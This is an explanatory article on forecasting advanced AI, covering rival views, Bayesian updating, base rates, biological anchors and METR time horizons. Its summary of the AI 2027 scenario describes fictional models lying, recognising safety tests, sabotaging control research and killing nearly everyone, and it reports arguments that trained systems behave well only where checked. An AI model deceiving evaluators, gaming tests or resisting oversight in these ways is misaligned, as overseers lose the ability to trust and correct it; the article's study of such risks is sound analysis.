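# Forecasting advanced AI progress and weighing evidence against one's own forecast

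## What is forecast, and which views of advanced AI compete

AI forecasting means predicting, usually with probabilities, what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. Some forecasters expect machines to outdo humans at every kind of intellectual work within a few years, while others expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did.

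People disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. Some forecasts concern capabilities, such as whether a system will pass a given benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), or the date of some milestone. Others concern effects on jobs, growth or war. A forecast of catastrophe needs a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how advanced AI could cause serious harm, including what people should see along the way. Skill at one kind of forecast does not carry over to another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a 2021 essay what 2026 would look like. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say those about its social impact were mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo concedes.

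Dates mean little without definitions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, broadly means AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, but each forecaster draws the line in a different place. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, the forecaster Eli Lifland gave three dates for three milestones:

- 2032 for the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI;
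- 2035 for AI that beats top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks;
- 2036 for superintelligence, whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median one.

These dates are medians, meaning Lifland thinks each event is as likely as not to have happened by then. The first two medians are three years apart, but Lifland's median for the gap between the two events is about a year and a quarter, because both distributions have long tails of late dates.

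### Why the evidence is thin

Someone forecasting a recession can begin with a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in a set of past cases judged similar. For AGI, the choice of cases is in dispute because nobody has yet built a machine smarter than its makers. Electricity and the internet are suitable comparisons if AI is one more general-purpose technology, but if it isn't, there are hardly any. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasting superhuman AI to predicting the course of a third world war, except that superhuman AI departs even further from past cases.

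The measures are also new. Forecasters rely most on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced it in 2025. When Lifland recorded the AXRP interview, some months before its release in August 2026, the best 50 percent horizon on software tasks was about 14 hours, up from roughly two a year earlier. By then METR was already running short of tasks hard enough to test the best models. Another measure, coding uplift (the factor by which AI tools speed up software engineers), had become difficult to estimate because doing so requires engineers to work without AI for a while, and they no longer want to.

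Forecasts of advanced AI are also hard to check because the outcome may come only once. A weather forecaster who announces a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred different days can count how often it rained. That count tests calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. The arrival of superintelligence won't happen a hundred times, so it allows no such count. When Lifland or anyone else gives AGI a 50 percent chance by some year, the number is a degree of belief, roughly the odds at which that person would accept a bet on either side, rather than an observed frequency. The best available substitute for a calibration test is a forecaster's record on other questions, so the field pays attention to superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

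Narayanan and Kapoor think people may not know whether someone has built AGI even after the fact, because the concept is so loose. They would rather see the effort go into measuring the present. They have a point, since the rival camps cannot even agree on how fast people are adopting AI now.

### Four views of what comes next

The best-known case for rapid change is *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that trains its AI above all to do AI research. In early 2026, the company's algorithmic progress is 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. In March 2027, the company runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder, but progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still need scarce chips. In August, it develops an AI that can do all of the research, and in December it develops superintelligence.

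For each step in the last stretch, the team estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then divided by the speed-up from AI. By Lifland's rough recollection of the figures, a step that would take humans three years takes about seven months when AI makes the work five times faster. The view depends on each step also speeding up the next one.

The rest of the plot is about politics and misalignment (AI with goals other than those its makers intended). China steals one of the models. A later model, Agent-4, sabotages the research meant to control it, and a committee of officials and executives has to choose between slowing down and racing on. The AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 if they race, while humans narrowly stay in control if they slow down.

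*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but any scenario this detailed is unlikely to come true as a whole. The team chose 2027 because it was their mode, the single most likely year, which comes well before the median when an event has a long tail of late dates. At publication, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen had medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AGI. By November 2025, when they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, these had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. In the later AXRP interview, Lifland thought the true figures might be somewhat earlier again, and said Kokotajlo still gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027. The scenario's predictions for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked.

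Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute focus much more on misalignment than on dates. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training shapes how a system behaves where its trainers can check, which is different from shaping what it ultimately pursues. They expect this difference to become lethal once the system surpasses humans and no longer needs their approval. They think it is hard to predict the year this will happen, but easy to predict the outcome if AI is built with anything like present methods.

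*AI 2027* works through a similar mechanism in detail. Its Agent-3 lies less and less often under honesty training, and the researchers cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Agent-4 recognises safety tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work, and behaves well in them. Kokotajlo's team still expects warning signs, such as probes of the model's internals that go off when it is thinking about deception. But this part of the scenario has less support than the timeline. Lifland told AXRP that the misalignment reflected the team's median opinion when they started, not a quantitative model, and recalled giving the particular goals in the story perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance.

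If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the next few years could still look reassuring, so their view is hard to test early. Whether well-behaved models count as evidence against it is a separate, lengthy debate.

Another camp accepts that AI systems will misbehave but expects engineers to fix the problems as they arise. No single text defines this view, but its plan resembles the one Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever proposed at OpenAI in 2023, which OpenBrain also follows in the scenario. Developers align the current model with known methods, check the result, then use that model to help align its successor. This requires progress to be gradual enough for each kind of failure to appear first in a system that people can still correct. People who hold this view expect plenty of visible misbehaviour, followed by fixes that still work in the next generation of models.

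In *AI 2027*, the plan fails at the checking stage because the company patches each problem it notices but cannot tell whether it has removed the cause. Yet Kokotajlo's team grants that if the AIs that automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment becomes much easier to spot and the story more hopeful. Lifland's forecast also gives some support to the gradualists. In the AXRP interview, his median time from Automated Coder to superintelligence is two years, but he gives about a one in five chance that it takes more than ten, which would allow a lot of time to find and fix problems.

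Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published two weeks after the scenario, focuses instead on the gap between an AI capability and its effect on society. Narayanan's slides of the same name, based on the essay, divide that gap into four stages: a method such as the large language model, a product such as an AI code editor, early adoption by individuals, and finally adaptation. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Users learn slowly, organisations rearrange their work more slowly still, and laws may have to change. Better models do not remove these limits, so the world of 2027 should look much like that of 2025. Though they call AI "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to have profound effects and, in the long run, to automate most cognitive tasks.

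Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from 2025 shows that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the reasoning mode automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as proof that product work matters, but it also suggests that some barriers to adoption can fall very quickly.

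Slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan therefore base their argument about misuse on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society builds resilience. A reader can accept their economics and reject their view of safety, as the journalist Derek Thompson does.

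The sharpest disagreement is over self-improvement. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that any list of things AI can't do will be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main bottlenecks are in the outside world, which AI has to learn from and work in, and that a better technical design doesn't remove them.

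### Where rival views predict the same thing

In July 2025, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none, which led to the joint statement in Asterisk. The table's first and last columns draw on that statement. The middle two camps have published no comparable list, so their entries follow from their arguments. A dagger marks predictions in the same row that agree.

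| What to watch | Research automates itself | Misalignment shows late | Failures get fixed | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tops the main 2025 benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Possible † | No stated forecast | No stated forecast | Possible † |
| AI still bungles simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Possible † | No stated forecast | No stated forecast | Possible † |
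| Strong AGI before 2029 | Probably not, but only just † | No date | No date | Probably not † |
| Pace of research when AI does part of it | Somewhat faster † | No stated forecast | Somewhat faster † | Somewhat faster † |
| Pace of research when AI does all of it | Explosive | Could be explosive | Gradual enough to correct errors | Limited by outside bottlenecks |
| Behaviour in safety tests | Improves while the danger grows † | Can improve while the danger grows † | Failures show early and fixes last | Failures persist, and outside controls contain them |

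In the statement, "strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything top humans do, faster and more cheaply. Both teams agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if strong AGI arrives within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed.

Some of this agreement means little, because saying that an outcome is possible or would not be very surprising risks almost nothing, and no one can score such a statement afterwards. The two teams took a real risk when they forecast that AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. One clear case of such a discovery could refute that forecast well before then.

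### Bayes' rule in odds

The daggers matter because of the way evidence ought to change a forecast. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and it is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence on one view divided by its probability on the rival view. Suppose a forecaster puts the odds at 1 to 3 for self-automating research against normal technology, and then sees an AI complete an open-ended research project alone. Suppose also that this had a 60 percent chance of happening by now on the first view and a 20 percent chance on the second.

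Likelihood ratio: 0.60 ÷ 0.20 = 3  
New odds: 1/3 × 3 = 1, or one to one

If these were the only two views, the probability of the first would have gone from 25 to 50 percent. With four views, the rule still holds for any pair, but the final probabilities also depend on the other two. If the forecaster had instead seen an AI system beat a benchmark, which is about equally probable on both views, the ratio would have been close to 1 and the odds would have barely changed.

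Narayanan and Kapoor make a claim of this kind about new models. They write that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, because it concerns how AI spreads, not what it can do. In effect, they set the likelihood ratio of a model release at about 1. They allow one exception. If AI begins to improve itself, their whole thesis becomes more likely to be wrong. That makes self-improvement a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger dispute. Citing early evidence from two case studies, Narayanan and Kapoor held as of August 2026 that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

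## Set a starting probability from base rates

Bayes' rule updates the odds on new evidence, but it doesn't supply the starting odds. Forecasters usually look for a base rate before they study the specific case, and they call the past cases that supply it the reference class. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. This is difficult for AGI because there are no past successes to count.

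### Laplace's rule and its main fault

Dividing successes by attempts gives AGI a chance of 0/70, which can't be right for something that well-funded laboratories are trying to build. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with the mirror image of this problem: if the sun has risen every day so far, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? His rule of succession assumes that each trial (here, a year of research) has the same chance of success, p, and that nobody knows what p is. Before the first trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. A run of n failures has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so each failure shifts weight towards the low values. The chance of success on the next trial is the average of p under the new weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

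∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

The result is the same as if someone had seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the real trials began.

AI research conventionally dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which makes 70 years without AGI. The chance for next year is therefore 1/72, or 1.4 percent. For the next ten years, the forecaster multiplies the yearly chances of failure, and nearly everything cancels:

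71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81  
Chance of AGI within ten years: 1 − 71/81 = 12 percent

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, made the same calculation as of 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and got a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson then explained why this figure shouldn't be trusted. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success, so a person applying it in 1956 would have put a 91 percent chance on AGI within ten years. Counting each month as a trial, instead of each year, would have given 99 percent. After 70 years of failure, switching from years to months only moves the ten-year figure from 12.3 to 12.5 percent, but the unreasonably high starting probability still inflates the answer.

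### Davidson's repair

Davidson keeps the machinery and replaces the 50 percent with a first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success that a sensible person would have given the first year of effort. If that chance is 1/N, the forecaster begins with one imaginary success and N − 1 imaginary failures. After n real failures, the chance of success within the next m years is:

m ÷ (N − 1 + n + m)

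Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The middle column below follows Davidson's figures, and the last column applies the formula to 70 years of failure.

| Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036, from 2020 | AGI by 2036, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Davidson favours values between 1/1000 and 1/100, and 1/300 if forced to choose one.

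The formula weakens the common sceptical argument that researchers have tried to build AGI for seventy years and failed. Past failure is mainly evidence against the view that AGI would be easy. If someone started with a yearly chance of 1 in 300, seventy years of failure lower it only to 1 in 370. Someone who gives AGI about a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2036 is pessimistic mostly because of their starting probability. Choosing a first-year chance of 1 in 1000 means believing in 1956 that the work had only an even chance of succeeding within 999 years.

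Years may also be the wrong unit for counting trials. The number of AI papers grew by about 11 percent a year over two decades, against 4.3 percent for the effective number of researchers in the United States as a whole, so each year of AI research held more attempts than a year in an ordinary field. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1 percent rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, or as a 1 percent rise in the largest amount of compute (computing power) anyone has used to develop a single system. Both quantities were growing fast, so either definition gives many trials before 2036.

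| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts counting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable. On that view, the failures of the previous century are weak evidence about later attempts, because nobody then had the hardware to succeed.

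Davidson's overall estimate gives a 30 percent weight to each of the three ways of counting and 10 percent to AGI being impossible. The result is an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, within a range from 1 to 18 percent. Davidson also calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, as it has, the central estimate would drop to 4.6 percent, though this still relies on guesses from 2020 about how fast compute would grow.

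A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of the model, calls the model useless because research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson agrees that research isn't a series of lottery draws, but replies that the model is equivalent to a probability distribution over how much effort AGI will take, which one can judge without believing in the draws. Davidson also tested models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. They gave almost no chance of success in the early years, but after about 50 years their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's. This agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain, and a forecaster who does know has better evidence than the model uses.

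### Which past cases count

The 1 in 300 also depends on the choice of reference class, and AGI belongs to several that give different base rates. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that people who treat probability as a degree of belief face their own version of this problem, just as those who define it as a frequency do, because an event's probability can change with how they classify it. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a paper from 2025, describes statistical methods that can keep the problem small across many predictions made at once, but it has no such remedy for a single case like AGI.

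Davidson relies most on the record of ambitious research goals. Eleven great scientific and technical efforts took a median of 75 years to succeed, but this list leaves out the fields that failed. Taken at face value, it might justify even odds of success within 50 years, or a first-year chance of 1 in 50. Davidson's more cautious reading is a 25 percent chance within a century, or a first-year chance of 1 in 300. About 1 in 170 famous mathematical conjectures is resolved each year. The data on conjectures are better, but proving a theorem is less like building AGI.

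General-purpose technologies give an upper limit on the starting probability of AGI. Davidson assumes that two past developments transformed work and society as much as AGI is expected to, and distributes them over the years in proportion to technological progress. This gives a first-year chance below 1 in 130, or at most about 5 percent for the ten years to 2036. The limit is a weak constraint because the true number of comparable developments may be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same class, citing electricity as an example of how slowly an invention spreads once it works, which is compatible with any date for AGI.

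Past jumps in technology are evidence about how suddenly AGI might arrive. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, from ship size to chess programs, and measured how many years ahead of the trend each advance came. Suppose a measure stands at 600, has been rising by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. The investigation found at least one jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the past in 12 of the 38 trends. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

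The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is an upper bound. Even these trends averaged only one such jump per thousand years, or about a 1 percent chance in any decade. A separate investigation, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, estimates that about 4 in 50 technologies have had such a jump, and suggests that this may still be too high. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts calls the default chance of a large jump "quite low" and finds the arguments for treating AI as an exception unconvincing, though not decisively so.

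This evidence counts less heavily against *AI 2027* than it might seem to. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships made eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress when compared with an ordinary growth curve, but none when compared with a hyperbolic curve, which steepens as it rises. AI that speeds up its own development could follow a hyperbolic curve without any such jump. The study is a better warning against reading too much into one impressive number. Large jumps turned up in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as size, but in none of the 6 that came close to measuring how well the product served its purpose.

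A base rate drawn from long-run economic growth depends on where the record begins. Output per person in the United States has risen steadily for 150 years, which suggests more of the same. Over several thousand years, technological progress has become much faster, so another acceleration would have a precedent. Davidson uses the long record to test the objection that people have been trying to automate their work since at least 5000 BC. Counting all those years equally would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2 percent, but little changed in most of them. If the years are weighted by economic growth, those from 5000 BC to 1956 count as only about 220 modern ones, and the chance is 2.7 percent, compared with 4.2 percent when the count starts in 1956.

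The comparison that worries people most is the arrival of a more capable species, which concerns what happens after superhuman AI exists, not when it will arrive. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) collects estimates of the share of species that die out when a more capable one appears, using cases such as the large animals that vanished soon after humans arrived. The estimates run from 0 to 67 percent. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.7 percent, but their geometric mean, which is much less sensitive to a few high values, is 0.5 percent. Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and biological weapons, have a mean of about 0.005 percent, more than a thousand times lower than the arithmetic mean for species.

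In the same collection, the estimated extinction risk from inventions that once looked threatening averages 3.9 percent, but this figure comes almost entirely from the method. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff adds half an imaginary case of extinction and half an imaginary case without it to the record. The estimate then depends on how many threatening inventions the writer chooses to list. A list of ten gives a risk of 4.5 percent per invention, and a list of eighty gives 0.6 percent.

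Freitas-Groff's reference classes put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side proposes the class it favours and the argument is never resolved. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person must accept to reach a high or low estimate. Anyone who gives a high estimate, for example, must accept the species comparison. This helps identify where people disagree, but it doesn't settle who is right. People also bring wider assumptions to their choice of class. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, sceptics tend to expect gradual change and a resilient world, while people concerned about AI risk tend to expect abrupt change.

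### Should extinction probabilities inform policy?

In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard estimates of existential risk from AI. They reason that a government that restricts what people may do has to justify itself to those people, and so has to explain any probability it relies on. They don't object in principle to probabilities for one-off events, and largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends such probabilities in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

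A forecaster could justify a probability with past cases (an inductive basis). Car insurers do this, and choosing a different set of drivers might change their estimates by 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine closely enough to support a number. Counting the deaths that AI has already caused wouldn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that there are too few to show a trend, and that they involve today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

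A starting probability could also come from a theory (a deductive basis) instead of base rates. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids this way because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and can calculate how big an impact would wreck agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.

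The remaining basis for a starting probability is subjective judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. After months of trying to persuade one another, the experts with the highest quarter of estimates were still at least a hundredfold above the superforecasters with the lowest quarter.

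Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on other questions can't show whose forecasts of rare events to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1 percent. The two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second forecaster is wrong only when the true probability is below 1 percent, which is about one question in a hundred, and the penalty for each error is tiny. To be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead would take about a hundred million questions with a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes severely. It would take about a trillion with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

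A habit of overestimating small risks can sometimes be detected, although Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it can't. The totals in their thought experiment are so large because the test mixes rare events with everything else. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If 1 percent had been right, there was only a 5 percent chance of that result, so it's good evidence of exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that extinction forecasts can't be tested, but the reason is simpler than the one they give. Such a test needs hundreds of comparable events that come due in reasonable time, and for extinction there are none.

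They also suspect that the numbers are too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. They say little about why the numbers might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a principle about government, and better statistics wouldn't settle whether to accept it.

The most direct reply is *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) by Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus. Hickman argues that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people, and that changes in a forecast are informative even when its level is doubtful. On December 15, 2021, Metaculus forecasters put a 34 percent chance on a Russian invasion of Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their forecast rose to 45 percent by January 28 and 70 percent on February 11, while some commentators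 still dismissed the possibility. Russia invaded on February 24. The example shows that a crowd can do well without an obvious base rate. It supports extinction forecasts less strongly, because the invasion question was settled within months and forecasters could react to a stream of news.

Another of Hickman's examples supports using numbers more strongly than Hickman intended. In it, a person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand after such an attack. These figures contradict each other, which nobody could have noticed if the person had only called the risk "very low". A 1 percent chance of the risk rising to one in a thousand makes today's risk at least one in 100,000, ten times what the person claims.

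*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is Rodriguez's interview with Karger, the research director of the institute that ran the tournament. Karger argues that people debating AI policy already assume the risk is big enough to matter, usually without saying how big, and that a published figure gives them something definite to disagree with. This bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, although Karger isn't answering them. Karger also concedes that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the published figures could be too high or too low.

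Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a later restatement of the sceptical case, answers that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches, prefer cheap and reversible measures, and set thresholds of observable harm that trigger more action. The advice is sensible, but governments still have to decide how much to spend and where to set the thresholds, and those decisions imply a rough estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes it down.

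Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds. The reference classes that Freitas-Groff collected give estimates that differ more than a thousandfold, none of these replies provides the missing theory, and a percentage alone is a poor basis for a costly law. Their case for leaving probabilities out of policy is weaker. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk of extinction, but as a reader commented on their essay, the same uncertainty undermines that claim. They also recommend policies that help across a range of estimates, but they would need numbers to answer Hickman's question about which range they mean.

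The dispute also doesn't affect most AI forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to have forecasts of benchmarks and economic effects, as long as the questions are meaningful. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, but only because the question defined matching human intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They think passing those exams reveals little about whether AI will replace workers.

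### When to leave the base rate

Davidson recommends dropping a base rate of this kind when something better is available. This can happen when progress towards a known endpoint is steady and measurable, as it was when engineers predicted how many transistors would fit on a chip. It can also happen when a project has unmistakable early stages. For example, nobody will found a large settlement on Mars without years of visible preparation. AI now has measures of progress, such as the time horizon, but people still dispute the endpoint.

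The base rate determines how strong the evidence must be to justify a given forecast. Davidson's 4.6 percent for AGI by 2036 is odds of about 1 to 21. A forecaster who starts there and ends at 50 percent is treating the detailed evidence as about 21 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. A forecaster who starts from Laplace's 12 percent needs a ratio of about 7. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen need evidence at least that strong, since their November 2025 medians for AGI all fell before 2036. Someone who starts from Davidson's figure and finds a ratio of 21 excessive should stop short of 50 percent, however vivid the details are.

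The evidence also has to be something the starting probability doesn't already include. Davidson's compute-based estimate of 15 percent accounts for an expected surge in computing power, so a forecaster who starts there and then raises the probability because of that surge counts it twice.

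## Extrapolate from a few measured trends

To go beyond a base rate, a forecaster can measure AI itself and extend the trend. This requires a quantity to track, its present level, its growth rate, and a finishing level at which the milestone counts as reached. If the quantity doubles every D months, the time needed is:

months to the milestone = D × log₂(finishing level ÷ present level)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings, which is three for eightfold growth. The arithmetic is easy, but nobody has observed the finishing level, and a growth rate measured over a few years may not last.

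### Biological anchors

The most influential forecast of this kind before ChatGPT took its finishing level from biology. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra counted computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and compared the task with six biological quantities, the anchors. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs while growing up:

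10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) = 10²⁴ FLOP

The highest anchor, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, is the computation that all animal nervous systems performed over evolution. Three anchors in between assume a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain, and differ in how long it must act before it learns whether it did well. The sixth uses the size of the human genome. Cotra gave the three network anchors a combined 65 percent of the weight, the lifetime anchor 5 percent, and the genome and evolution anchors 10 percent each. The remaining 10 percent covered the chance that none of the six would be enough.

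To get dates, Cotra projected how fast chips would become cheaper, training methods more efficient and budgets larger. Together, these projections give the largest training run anyone could afford in each year. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the weighted estimates that fall below that year's largest run. It passed 50 percent around 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the premise in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the brain's consumption is almost no guide to a machine's. Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to forecast human-level machines by 2010. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the method was useful for setting rough bounds on the date.

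The growth rates turned out to matter more than the biology. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, later estimated that for language models it halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation needed by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000. Cotra had already moved the median to 2040 by 2022.

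The low anchors also look more plausible than their weights suggested. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from IT之家. That is at most a hundred times the lifetime anchor. These models haven't had the effect of an industrial revolution, so the higher anchors could still be right, but few people in 2020 expected that models this capable could be trained with so little computation.

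### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters would rather extrapolate what AI can do than how much computation goes into it. Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to this because models soon reach the top score and researchers must switch to a harder test with a different scale. METR's time horizon puts easy and hard tests on one scale by rating tasks according to how long they take a person.

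METR first combined three sets of tasks. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, one set has 66 simple steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, while another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

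chance of success on a task of length t = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

β sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the 50 percent time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. On the same curve, the 80 percent horizon is shorter by 1.39 ÷ β doublings. If β is 0.6, that is 2.3 doublings, or a factor of five. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80 percent horizon of a little over three hours and a 99 percent horizon of about five minutes.

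In 2025 METR reported that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The growth rate depends on the starting model. The horizon doubled about every 4.7 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, but every three months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

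Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach a working month, or 167 hours. From 12 hours, this takes 3.8 doublings:

- 27 months at the original rate of seven months per doubling
- 18 months at the rate since GPT-4
- 11 months at the rate since GPT-5

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. At 4.7 months per doubling, a one-month horizon is two years away from the lower end and six months away from the upper end. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, said it was no exaggeration to call the measurement "extremely noisy."

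The noise comes from a shortage of hard tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its revised suite had relatively few of these left. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached a 50 percent horizon of about 16 hours and solved nearly everything in the suite, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that it had "broken" the graph. For models much stronger than Mythos, a horizon measured with this suite can be little more than a lower bound.

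In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replies that the suite is exhausted only at the 50 percent level and still has plenty of room at 80 or 95 percent. That's a good reason to track the 80 percent horizon, but the suite still needs longer tasks, because the horizon at every threshold will eventually reach the same limit.

Other critics doubt that the tasks represent real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from it: software scores every answer, no task involves working with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR's *Notes*, an index of its informal research, includes a finding that gives these critics some support. Maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written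 changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

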